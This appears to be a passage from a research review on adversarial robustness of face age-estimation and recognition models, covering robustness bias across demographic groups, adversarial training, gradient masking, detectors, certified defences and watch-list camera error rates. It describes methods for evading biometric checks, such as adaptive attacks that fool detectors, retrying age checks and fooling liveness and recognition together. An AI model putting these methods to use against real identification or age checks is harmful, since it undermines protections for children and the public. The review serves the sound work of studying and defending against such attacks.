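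A wide margin is harder to use when the age limit is 16, because it would turn away many people who are old enough but have few other ways to prove it. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to the same article.

NIST tests commercial age estimators independently. Its first report from the current series of tests, published in May 2024, covered six algorithms that developers had volunteered. Biometric Update reported at the time that their false positive rates at a challenge age of 25 ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. By May 2025 the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

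Results for younger children were weaker. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 a Yoti algorithm had the third-lowest false positive rate for ages 8 to 12, at 8.3%. This is close to the seven research models' average of 12.1% for children in unaltered photographs, although the photographs and age ranges differ. NIST's listed accuracy measures don't include a flip rate, so they don't measure how much a drawn beard would change these algorithms' decisions.

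A deployed check may be harder to defeat than a model tested alone, because it may use a short video instead of one photograph, require ID when the estimated age is close to the threshold, or monitor the account's later activity for signs that the user is a child. It may also be easier to defeat, because a child can try again. One 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that TikTok stops her livestreams when it detects that she is under 18, but lets her start again after ten minutes. If each attempt at a check had an independent 10% chance of success, a child who made five attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a low flip rate for a single photograph still understates the risk when retries are unlimited.

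Many children never face an age check. Australia has a minimum age for social media, but early evidence from its online safety regulator, cited by Biometric Update, indicates that platforms had not asked most of the children who still held accounts to go through age assurance.

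## Are some groups' faces easier to misclassify?

Some groups' faces are easier to misclassify than others, but which groups depends on the model, the photographs and the kind of alteration. On one dataset, six age classifiers were all less robust on Black people's faces than on other faces. Differences between men and women are less consistent, and several tests found almost none.

### Equal accuracy, unequal distance

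A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which its answer switches from one class to another. The distance d(x) from an image x to this boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. For a linear model with two classes and a score f(x) = w · x + b, measured by overall length, it is

d(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

Clean accuracy counts the faces on the correct side of the decision boundary, however close to it they are. Two groups can therefore have the same clean accuracy but differ in how easy they are to attack. In this invented example, an age classifier is right for 80 of 100 faces in each group. The table shows the perturbation budget needed to change each correct answer.

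| Group | Already wrong | Up to 1/256 | Over 1/256, up to 2/256 | Over 2/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 24 | 24 |

With a budget of 2/256, the best possible attack lowers accuracy to 60% for group A and 24% for group B. An audit using only unaltered photographs would find no difference between the two groups.

A classifier can be less accurate for one group without being more vulnerable to attack on that group's faces. For example, it might be right for 90% of one group and 60% of another, while an attack flips the same share of correct answers in both.

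### Measuring the distance

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term "robustness bias" for a classifier whose decision boundary is significantly closer to, or farther from, one group's images than everyone else's. For a group P and a distance τ, they compute

I_P(τ) = share of group P that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary

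At τ = 0 this is the group's clean accuracy, and it falls as τ grows. To summarise the whole curve, they compare the area under it with the area for the other groups:

σ(P) = (area for P − area for the others) / area for the others

A negative σ means that the group is less robust. However, σ depends on both distance and clean accuracy, because the area under the curve equals the group's clean accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified faces. If that average were the same in two groups but clean accuracy was 60% in one and 75% in the other, σ for the first group would be −0.2.

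Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The result is only an upper bound on d(x). If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.5, the boundary is at most 0.5 away, but a better attack might succeed at 0.2. If an attack searches less effectively on one group's photographs, it will make that group look more robust than it is.

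Their third method, randomised smoothing, averages the model's output over many noisy copies of an image. It gives a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's output. This radius is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the two kinds of estimate are not upper and lower bounds on the same distance.

Nanda and colleagues checked the estimates against exact distances, which they could calculate for a simple linear model. The estimates from each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and those from smoothing matched in 101. Guessing would be right about half the time. Only about 20 of these groups came from face datasets, and the rest were classes of objects and animals.

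### Differences on UTKFace and Adience

Nanda and colleagues trained six networks on UTKFace to sort faces into five age groups. The networks were 66% to 71% accurate on unaltered images. In all six, the faces of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than other faces, while those of Asian people and of children up to 15 were more robust. The size of these differences varied a lot between networks. Faces of people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 were less robust than others in some networks and more robust in others.

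The consistent results suggest that something in the photographs themselves contributes to the gap, though it may not be race. Nanda and colleagues analysed race and age separately, so if the Asian people in UTKFace were more often children, part of their apparent robustness would be due to age. Differences in clean accuracy could also contribute, since they affect σ.

Nanda and colleagues found barely any robustness bias by gender on Adience. They split the photographs at random instead of using the official folds, and the six networks they tested had clean accuracies of only 46% to 51%. They did not test for bias by race on Adience, where people with darker skin are a small minority.

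Five of the six networks had first been trained to classify objects in ImageNet. These five already showed some robustness bias after one pass through the face photographs, while the sixth, trained from scratch, showed almost none. Nanda and colleagues conclude that earlier training can introduce bias. But the sixth network was still doing little better than chance, so the difference in bias may only reflect how quickly the networks learned the new task.

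To reduce the bias, Nanda and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for differences between groups in the share of correctly classified faces that lie farther than a distance τ from the decision boundary. The penalty made the groups' distances more similar. Equal distances aren't necessarily an improvement, because a model can also produce them by moving the boundary closer to the better-protected group.

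### Can training for equal accuracy make attacks easier?

A common way to make a classifier fairer is to penalise differences in its errors between groups. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined training that minimises

L(D) + λ · Σ |L(D_a) − L(D)|

where L(D) is the average loss over all the data, L(D_a) is the loss for group a, and λ sets the weight of fairness. They found that a larger λ can make the model easier to attack.

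Their explanation uses a model that gives each image a single score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the scores of class A are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of class B are centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally large. A threshold of 1.66 gives the fewest errors overall, but it misclassifies more of class B because B's scores are more spread out. The threshold that gives both classes equal accuracy is

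0 + (4 − 0) / (2 + 1) = 1.33

The table shows accuracy at both thresholds, before and after an attack that can move any score by 0.5.

| Threshold | A, clean | B, clean | A, attacked | B, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66, fewest errors | 95.2% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| 1.33, equal accuracy | 90.9% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 86.1% | 82.9% |

Moving the threshold towards class A puts it where A's scores are more densely packed, so the attack can push more of them across it. Average clean accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, while accuracy under attack falls by 2. The two classes also become unequal again under attack, this time to A's disadvantage.

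Tran and colleagues prove that, within limits on the spreads, the equal-accuracy threshold has the smallest average distance to the scores of any threshold between the two centres. This is because, when two equally large classes have equal error rates, half of all the scores lie on each side of the threshold. The threshold is therefore the median, the point with the smallest average distance to all the scores.

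Experiments on UTKFace gave similar results. When Tran and colleagues increased λ, errors on clean images rose and accuracy became more equal across groups. A randomised gradient sign attack also changed up to 9% more correct answers than in a model trained without the penalty. They also report a sharp fall in distance to the boundary, but they estimated it from the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which measures the model's confidence and only roughly approximates distance.

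The proof covers only the case where the two groups are also the two classes, so it doesn't apply directly to, say, Black and white women, whom a model should place in the same class. It also assumes that the scores stay fixed while the threshold moves. Better photographs of a group the model classifies poorly could change the scores and might improve both accuracy and robustness.

Tran and colleagues also found a way to reduce the conflict. With an ordinary loss, a few badly misclassified faces can greatly shift the boundary. Capping each face's loss at 1 limits their influence, and it made the fairer models less vulnerable.

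### Training for both

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, argue that fairness and robustness can support each other. They studied an attack designed to create unfairness by raising a classifier's scores for one group and lowering them for another. On a CelebA gender classifier, a perturbation of 0.1 increased the gap between young and old people in the true positive rate (the share of positive cases the model gets right) from 0.03 to 0.86. Fairness measured on clean photographs can therefore disappear under attack, a point that Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) also make in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*. The result doesn't show that either age group is naturally closer to the decision boundary, because the attacker deliberately pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

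For some faces, an attack on fairness and an attack on accuracy push the score in the same direction. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial images correctly, can therefore help against both. In tests on CelebA and three datasets of personal records, Chai and Wang found that gaps between groups grew more slowly under attack when models had adversarial training. Combining it with a fairness method worked better, but fairness methods alone did not give this protection.

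Chai and Wang's results are compatible with those of Tran and colleagues. Chai and Wang compared models trained on adversarial images with models trained normally. When Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with their fairness penalty, adversarial training increased the estimated distance to the decision boundary, but a heavier fairness penalty still reduced it. The two papers also define fairness differently. Tran and colleagues equalise accuracy across groups, while Chai and Wang mainly compare how often each group gets a positive prediction.

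Adversarial training can itself create inequalities. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training with larger perturbations widens the differences in robust accuracy between classes. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, try to reduce these differences by finding hard examples and adding altered versions of them to the training data. Both papers compare classes of images, so their results may not carry over to groups of people.

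### Commercial services and damaged photographs

Ordinary blur and noise also affect groups differently. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs, applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, at five strengths each. A result counted as an error when the service found a different number of faces than it had found in the original photograph. The table gives average error rates across the three services. Casual Conversations is a dataset from Facebook, and MIAP is one from Google.

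| Dataset | Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Men and women | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Casual Conversations | Men and women | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| MIAP | Men and women | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| UTKFace | Men and women | about 9.0% | about 9.0% |
| Casual Conversations | Darker and lighter skin | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Casual Conversations | Dim and bright light | 12.5% | 7.8% |

Lighting made a much bigger difference than gender or skin type. Older people had higher error rates than younger people on all four datasets.

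Amazon's service also estimates gender and age. It got the gender wrong for 9.1% of the original Casual Conversations photographs and 21.6% of the corrupted ones, and its average age error rose from 5.9 to 8.3 years. With one type of blur, the gender error reached 61%. This is worse than random guessing, so the figure may include faces that the service failed to find.

A follow-up by Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added three academic face detectors. Corruption affected men's faces more in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, women's faces more in 4, and neither more in 1. The detectors did worse on older people than on middle-aged people in every comparison, and all six did worse on darker skin. But only one dataset had skin-type labels, and in that dataset the gap between skin types disappeared in dim light. The commercial detectors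 were no fairer than the academic ones.

Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, found much larger gaps in gender and age predictions from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They altered photographs with filters in GIMP, a free image editor, to imitate grainy pictures, spread pixels and newspaper print. The group with the worst results varied:

- On FairFace photographs, Amazon's gender accuracy was up to 74 percentage points lower for East Asian men than for the best group.
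- On the Chicago Face Database, Face++ had a gap of 93 points in gender accuracy, to the disadvantage of Black women.
- On FairFace, Microsoft's largest gaps were always to the disadvantage of Black men.

These are the most extreme results from many combinations of service, filter and group. A gap of 93 points means Face++ classified at most 7% of the Black women correctly, far below chance. It may have labeled almost every altered face "male", which would make its accuracy very high for men and very low for women.

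Jaiswal and colleagues call their study an adversarial audit, but they didn't calculate the alterations to fool a model. Like the Dooley tests, the study measures how well services work on poor images, which is relevant to surveillance cameras. It doesn't measure the smallest perturbation an attacker would need.

### Recognition models

In face recognition, people in one group can be easier to impersonate while people in another can more easily avoid being recognized, because the change an attack needs depends on how far a pair's similarity score is from the threshold. If strangers in one group tend to have higher scores, impersonation within that group takes a smaller change. Dodging, where a person avoids being matched to their own photos, takes a larger change if same-person scores are also higher in that group.

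Recent studies give mixed and mostly indirect evidence on whether some groups' faces are easier to misclassify. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) covered parts of the face that recognition models rely on. This lowered similarity scores for people of every ethnicity tested, and the results suggest methods for avoiding recognition could work better for women. *FairDeFace* (2025), which tests methods for obscuring faces, found that average demographic bias depended on which collection of photographs was used.

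*DiffMI* (2025) found only small differences between demographic groups. Its attack reconstructs a face from an embedding, and demographic bias reduced its success against ArcFace by at most 1.3%. The attack generates a whole new face, so this result is weak evidence about small perturbations.

*FIDA* (2026) tested a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a particular feature, such as glasses or a lip colour, later triggers a wrong answer. The attack's success varied somewhat between the five racial groups in UTKFace. People who happen to have the trigger feature could also set off the error, and this could happen more often in some groups than others, but the study did not measure how often.

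## Which defences work, and how are they tested?

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial images with their correct labels, is the most dependable defence tested on face models. It makes attacks harder but does not stop them all, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Several other defences work well only against attackers who don't know about them, so a defence's score means little without a description of the attack used to test it.

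### Training on worst-case images

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training replaces each photograph with its most damaging version within a perturbation budget ε:

minimise over w the average of [ max J_w(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε ]

In the inner maximisation, the software attacks the current weights by altering a batch of photographs to increase the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions, which is the outer minimisation, and repeats the attack on the new weights. Researchers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few gradient steps. A nine-step attack adds nine gradient computations per batch, so training takes roughly ten times as long.

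Yang and colleagues trained recognition models this way in 2020, using nine steps and a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. They compared the results with those of simple changes to the input. The table gives the median change, in brightness levels, that an iterated white-box attack needed to succeed.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
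| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |

Undefended models failed when pixel values changed by less than 2 levels, so adversarial training made the attacker change each value at least five times as much. The benefit was smaller when the attack limited the overall length of the perturbation, a limit not used in training. Against the strongest attack of that kind, the median root-mean-square change was 1.4 to 2.5 levels for adversarially trained models and 0.4 to 0.9 for undefended ones.

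Yang and colleagues measured the 91% accuracy at each model's most favourable threshold. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested four adversarially trained models from the same software library at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and found that they recognised only 12.8% to 51.9% of same-person pairs. A phone using the best of these models would reject its owner about half the time.

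### How gradient masking hides a weakness

Gradient masking is a defence failure in which the gradients stop being useful to an attacker although the model's errors remain. Suppose only one pixel value matters, and a model's score for the right answer is

s(δ) = 1 − 0.5 δ

where δ is the change in brightness levels. The answer becomes wrong when the score drops below zero, at a change of just over 2 levels. Now suppose a defence adds a small ripple (with the angle in radians):

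s(δ) = 1 − 0.5 δ + 0.1 sin(10 δ)

At δ = 0 the slope is now −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so a gradient sign attack meant to lower the score moves the pixel value down instead of up. With a budget of 4 levels, it ends at δ = −4, where the score is about 2.9 and the answer is still right. The defence would appear perfect in a test that used only this attack. But raising the pixel value by about 2.1 levels produces an error, and an attacker could find that change by computing the image on a similar model without the ripple.

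A network trained on one-step adversarial images can lower its loss on them by moving its decision boundary away from the photographs, but it can also do so by making its own gradients misleading. In the second case, according to Liao, images computed against the trained network no longer fool other networks well, while images computed against other networks still fool the trained one.

JPEG compression in the table above has a similar weakness. Among attacks that limited the overall length of the perturbation, an iterated gradient attack needed a median root-mean-square change of 1.36 levels to evade a model with JPEG compression, while the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack needed 0.75. Undefended models failed at 0.54 to 0.85 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so most of the apparent protection came from testing with a weaker attack.

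Results suggest gradient masking if a single-step attack does more damage than an iterated one, or if adversarial images made using another network do more damage than a white-box attack. Accuracy that stays above chance at a very large budget is another sign. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so if a classifier still seems to work at that budget, the attack algorithm has failed and the result does not show that the classifier is robust.

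### Two networks that train on each other's images

Liao's method, simultaneous adversarial training, avoids training a network on images computed from its own gradients. It works as follows:

1. Train VGG16-Face and ResNet50-Face on unaltered photographs from Adience.
2. Take a batch of photographs and compute one set of adversarial images against each network, using the randomised gradient sign step with a budget of 16/256.
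3. Adjust VGG16-Face to classify both the unaltered photographs and ResNet50-Face's adversarial images correctly. Adjust ResNet50-Face in the same way, using VGG16-Face's images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new images against the updated networks.

For network A, with images x_B computed against network B, the loss is

loss_A = J_A(x, y) + r₁ · J_A(x_B, y) + r₂ · D_A

The constants r₁ and r₂ set the weight of each term. The last term, D_A, comes from a small extra classifier that predicts from A's internal features whether an image is adversarial. Training pushes A to make this prediction difficult by producing similar features for altered and unaltered faces. Liao expected this to help VGG16-Face in particular, because it lacks batch normalisation, a step that standardises the values inside a network. The whole procedure took 20 hours on one graphics processor.

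Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier method from Tramèr and colleagues, also uses images from other networks, but those networks stay fixed. In Liao's method, the images keep changing because the partner network does. The table compares exact accuracy on Adience. The training did not use ResNet101 or InceptionResNetV2.

| Network tested | Images computed against | Budget | Undefended | Ensemble | Simultaneous |
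|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-Face | ResNet50-Face | 16/256 | 35.39% | not reported | 52.40% |
| ResNet50-Face | VGG16-Face | 16/256 | 16.25% | not reported | 43.25% |
| VGG16-Face | ResNet101 | 16/256 | 31.29% | 35.87% | 37.40% |
| ResNet50-Face | ResNet101 | 16/256 | 22.59% | 25.84% | 29.19% |
| VGG16-Face | InceptionResNetV2 | 32/256 | 37.74% | 39.61% | 42.59% |
| ResNet50-Face | InceptionResNetV2 | 32/256 | 40.23% | 43.12% | 48.26% |
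| VGG16-Face | VGG16-Face | 16/256 | 4.30% | not reported | 7.22% |
| ResNet50-Face | ResNet50-Face | 16/256 | 8.79% | not reported | 12.56% |

The networks learned to resist images from their partner network much better than images from other networks. VGG16-Face gained 17 percentage points on images from its partner, ResNet50-Face, but only 6 on images from the unseen ResNet101. Under white-box attack, neither network did noticeably better than random guessing, and an iterated attack would probably lower these figures further.

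Liao checked for gradient masking. If retraining had merely hidden the networks' gradients, images computed against them should have lost their effect on other networks, but they didn't. An undefended InceptionV3 correctly classified 14.49% of the images computed against VGG16-Face before retraining and 14.32% of those computed afterwards. For ResNet50-Face, the figure fell from 23.03% to 19.67%. This is good evidence against severe masking, though a strong white-box attack would have been a more direct test.

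The method beat ensemble training by 1.5 to 5.1 points in the four comparisons. But Tramèr and colleagues' original version of ensemble training includes images computed against the network being trained. Liao left these out, so the comparisons aren't with full ensemble training. The advantage also seems to depend on the data, since Liao found no significant gain over ensemble training on ImageNet or handwritten digits.

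The choice of partner changes which attacks the network resists. When ResNet50-Face trained with a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet instead of with VGG16-Face, its accuracy was 2.4 points higher on ResNet101's images and 2.6 points lower on InceptionResNetV2's. Training two copies with the same starting weights did not converge.

### Did the training make ResNet50-Face worse?

Liao gives accuracies on unaltered photographs of 59.08% for ResNet50-Face and 56.73% for VGG16-Face before the training. In discussing the trained networks, the paper gives 51.77% for ResNet50-Face and 56.29% for VGG16-Face. Liao doesn't comment on the difference. Simultaneous training seems to have lowered ResNet50-Face's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and VGG16-Face's by 0.4, although the figures might come from separate training runs.

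If the fall is real, it cancels much of the benefit. Against ResNet101's images, ResNet50-Face gained 6.6 points. Suppose a share q of the photographs that reach the model are adversarial images of this kind. The training then improves overall accuracy only if

6.60 q > 7.31 (1 − q)

which means q has to exceed 53%. For VGG16-Face, the same calculation gives about 7%. Few age classifiers would face so many attacks, but the average isn't everything, since one successful attack may matter more than several ordinary mistakes.

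### The newest results for recognition models

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, report a defence that keeps accuracy on ordinary photographs high. It targets visible edits, such as slight ageing or a change of pose, which leave a person recognisable to other people. Their attack, BoundStyle, first finds the internal code l from which an image generator, G, reproduces a photograph. It then changes the code by an amount δ, whose length may not exceed a budget β, so as to minimise

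s(G(l + δ), r)

where s is the recognition model's similarity score and r is a stored photograph of the same person.

A full attack takes 30 steps, which would be too slow for training, so the defence uses a three-step version. Training combines ordinary photographs, edited ones, and edited ones with added pixel perturbations of up to 24/255. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that two networks still recognised under white-box attack, before and after this training. DiffPrivate is another editing attack, which was not used in training. VGG-Face here is a set of photographs, not the network of that name.

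| Network and photographs | BoundStyle, budget 2 | BoundStyle, budget 3 | DiffPrivate, budget 4 | DiffPrivate, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | 70.8% to 84.3% | 39.5% to 50.7% | 71.8% to 86.6% | 33.8% to 47.2% |
| RepVGG, LFW | 69.4% to 84.7% | 40.5% to 54.3% | 72.7% to 92.6% | 38.0% to 50.0% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | 59.6% to 65.4% | 34.6% to 35.3% | 30.3% to 41.9% | 17.4% to 18.1% |
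| RepVGG, VGG-Face | 60.3% to 69.9% | 32.0% to 35.7% | 32.3% to 43.2% | 17.4% to 20.6% |

Recognition of unaltered pairs stayed above 99%. The gains are clear on LFW and smaller on VGG-Face. The VGG-Face rise from 34.6% to 35.3% is a single pair out of 156. At the largest budgets, people also found the edited faces much harder to verify, so some of the recognition failures there may reflect a real change in apparent identity.

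These figures can't be compared directly with the 2020 results, because the edits and the thresholds differ. Shapira and colleagues tested only dodging, and they allowed a false match rate of 1 in 100, a thousand times the rate NIST uses to compare algorithms. A stricter threshold would lower the share of pairs recognised under attack.

Protection against one attack can weaken a model against another. An older defence trains networks on faces partly covered by adversarial patches, to protect them against patterned eyeglasses. On LFW it helped against DiffPrivate, but at BoundStyle's largest budget it lowered RepVGG's recognition rate from 40.5% to 34.5%.

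### Detecting adversarial images

A detector is designed to reject altered images before they reach the face model, without changing the model. Some detectors are separate classifiers trained on altered and unaltered pictures. Others look for unusual values in the face model's internal features.

Detectors can be very accurate against attacks they know, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found with cloaked photographs. Nobody had designed those cloaks to get past a detector, however. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, treats the detector as part of the target. Instead of raising only the face model's loss J, it raises

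J(x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's confidence that the image is adversarial and λ sets how much weight evasion gets. Liao cites two feature-based detectors for general images that fell to stronger attacks in 2017, with only slightly larger perturbations. A high detection rate for faces therefore needs the same kind of test before it counts as evidence of security.

False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million uploaded photographs are adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 adversarial images and 9,999 ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues add that people also edit pictures innocently, for example with beauty filters, and that even a perfect detector doesn't establish whether an edited face matches the stored one.

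### Cleaning the image first

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the face model. The simplest methods blur or compress the picture. The more elaborate DiffPure adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restore a clean picture. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish methods that transform every input from those that clean only images flagged as adversarial. Altering genuine photographs could cause false rejections. The second approach avoids this but depends on the detector's accuracy.

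Shapira and colleagues tested purification on images computed against the undefended networks, so the attacks were not designed to get past it. DiffPure raised recognition by up to 36.6 percentage points under DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points under BoundStyle. Simple filters raised recognition by up to 31.5 points under DiffPrivate and by at most 6 under BoundStyle. The likely reason is that purification can remove the faint pixel changes that DiffPrivate adds to its visible edits, but cannot reverse BoundStyle's changes to the face itself, such as making it look slightly older.

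In StyleAT's own tests, the defence was much weaker against an attacker who knew about it. The defended RepVGG recognised 88.9% of the LFW pairs when DiffPrivate computed its images against the undefended version with a budget of 6, but only 50.0% when the attacker had the defended network's weights. Shapira and colleagues didn't run the equivalent test on DiffPure, so its gain of 36.6 points is best read as protection against attackers who don't expect it.

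### Guarantees and their limits

Certified robustness is proved rather than tested by running attacks. A certificate gives a radius around an image within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a certificate for a wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong. The useful measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius at least as large as the chosen perturbation budget.

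Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, gave the first such guarantee for recognition systems that compare people absent from the training data. Their condition is that the network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embedding never moves further than the image does:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

A short geometric argument shows why this helps. If the embedding has length R before any rescaling, a perturbation of length r < R can turn it by an angle of at most arcsin(r/R). Suppose Anna's face makes an angle θ with her stored photograph, and the system accepts angles up to T. Nobody can then make the system miss her with a perturbation shorter than

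R · sin(T − θ)

provided that T − θ is no more than 90 degrees. If Anna scores 0.68 and the threshold is 0.45, the angles are 47.2 and 63.3 degrees. With R = 1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.28. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an ArcFace crop, that is roughly a third of one brightness level per value.

The radius grows with R, and Paik and colleagues found that ordinary training methods led to very small guarantees. A likely cause is that comparing faces by angle does not reward a network for producing long embeddings. Paik and colleagues developed a different training method that gives larger guarantees.

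*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested Paik and colleagues' certified model, which recognised 84.0% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, far more than the adversarially trained models did. The paper also tested an attack that uses the similarity scores a system returns to generate a whole new face, for example one of a different apparent gender, that still matches the target person. The attack succeeded in 76% to 91% of attempts against the certified model, depending on the kind of face it generated. The certificate covers only small perturbations of an existing face, so these results don't contradict it.

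The same attack never succeeded against the four adversarially trained models. This comparison makes them look better than they are, because they also rejected half or more of the genuine pairs.

Randomised smoothing, which relies on many noisy copies of an image, offers another route to a certificate. As *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, the method abstains when it can't establish that one answer has a probability p above one half. Otherwise the guaranteed radius is

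σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and p is at least 90%, the radius is 0.32. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extended smoothing from class labels to embeddings, though its computing cost remained a problem.

Proofs can also fail because many assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found images that broke the certificates of a formally verified checker for this reason. An adversary who controlled the network's weights could make the checker issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's repaired version bounds the rounding error separately and takes only milliseconds per image. These tests did not involve faces, but the same problem could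 affect any face model whose proof assumes exact arithmetic.

### Liveness checks do a different job

Presentation attack detection, which includes liveness detection, checks whether a live, unaltered face is in front of the camera. It doesn't identify the person.

A liveness check may miss a digital attack because the altered image still shows a live person. The system also needs a way to verify that the file came straight from its own camera. A detector trained to find prints and masks may also miss someone wearing patterned glasses, since that person is live too.

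A system that combines a liveness check with a recognition model accepts an attacker only if both fail. In an example with invented numbers, the liveness check passes 95% of people in patterned glasses and 5% of printed photographs, while the recognition model wrongly accepts 20% of the people in glasses and 90% of the prints. If the two results are independent, the glasses succeed 19% of the time and the prints 4.5%, with the liveness check providing nearly all the protection against prints but very little against the glasses. If the liveness check is also a neural network, an adaptive attacker can try to fool both models together, which the 3D-printed attack AT3D has shown is possible.

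### What a credible evaluation reports

In a credible evaluation, researchers state whether the attacker has the model's weights, has an undefended copy of the model, or can only submit images. They also state whether the attacker knows about the defence. The strongest test gives the attacker full access to the system, including any detector or cleaning step. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should average its gradients over many random versions of the defence, because a gradient from one version may work only against that version.

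The evaluation then gives results for a range of perturbation budgets, including one large enough to defeat any model. The attack should start from several random points and run until further steps no longer help. Shapira and colleagues checked this and stopped BoundStyle at 30 steps and DiffPrivate at 70. Liao's evaluation includes adversarial images made with networks that were not used in training, which many white-box studies omit, but it has no iterated attack. A thorough study would include both, since images from such networks can expose gradient masking that a white-box attack misses.

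An attack's measured success against a recognition model can depend heavily on the match threshold. When *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* used a separate model to generate male faces, 2.6% fooled one adversarially trained model at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and 63.0% fooled it at the threshold that gave it its best overall accuracy. But at the first threshold the model recognised only 12.8% of same-person pairs, and at the second it matched 16.6% of pairs of different people without any attack. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the false match rate and the share of unaltered same-person pairs that the system recognises. The number of test images and the margin of error also matter, especially when two defences differ by only a few percentage points.

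Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* that testing robustness with attacks takes considerable effort and expertise, while formal analysis is extremely slow. This may be why a company buying a face recognition system often can't repeat the tests itself.

A defence meant for live cameras also needs physical trials with several wearers, different distances and lighting, and people wearing ordinary glasses or make-up for comparison. Simulation is a poor substitute for these trials. It greatly exaggerated the attack's effect in the face-paint experiment, so a defence that seemed to work on the simulated pairs might have had few errors to correct on real faces.

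## What are the risks for surveillance and identification systems in use?

For systems in use, there is better evidence of harm from ordinary errors, printed faces and substituted video than from computed perturbations. The consequences also depend on what the system is for. A wanted person whom a watch-list camera fails to recognise passes unnoticed, while a traveller whom a border gate fails to recognise has to queue for an officer.

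### Watch-list cameras

Live facial recognition compares every face in a camera feed with a watch-list. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries and each comparison has a false match rate of one in a million. For a passer-by who isn't on the list, the chance of a false alert is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

On a street with 20,000 passers-by, that means about 200 false alerts, or 1 in 100 people. UK police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, a tenth of this system's rate. Reducing the list to 1,000 entries or the false match rate to one in ten million would bring the system to about 1 in 1,000.

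Real systems can be much more accurate than the one in the example. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a commercial product for the police. With 18,000 watchlist entries and a threshold that some deployments have used, the product gave a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 passers-by. That is roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons, a hundredth of the rate in the example. The estimate is rough because only three volunteers triggered false alerts, even with a list ten times as long.

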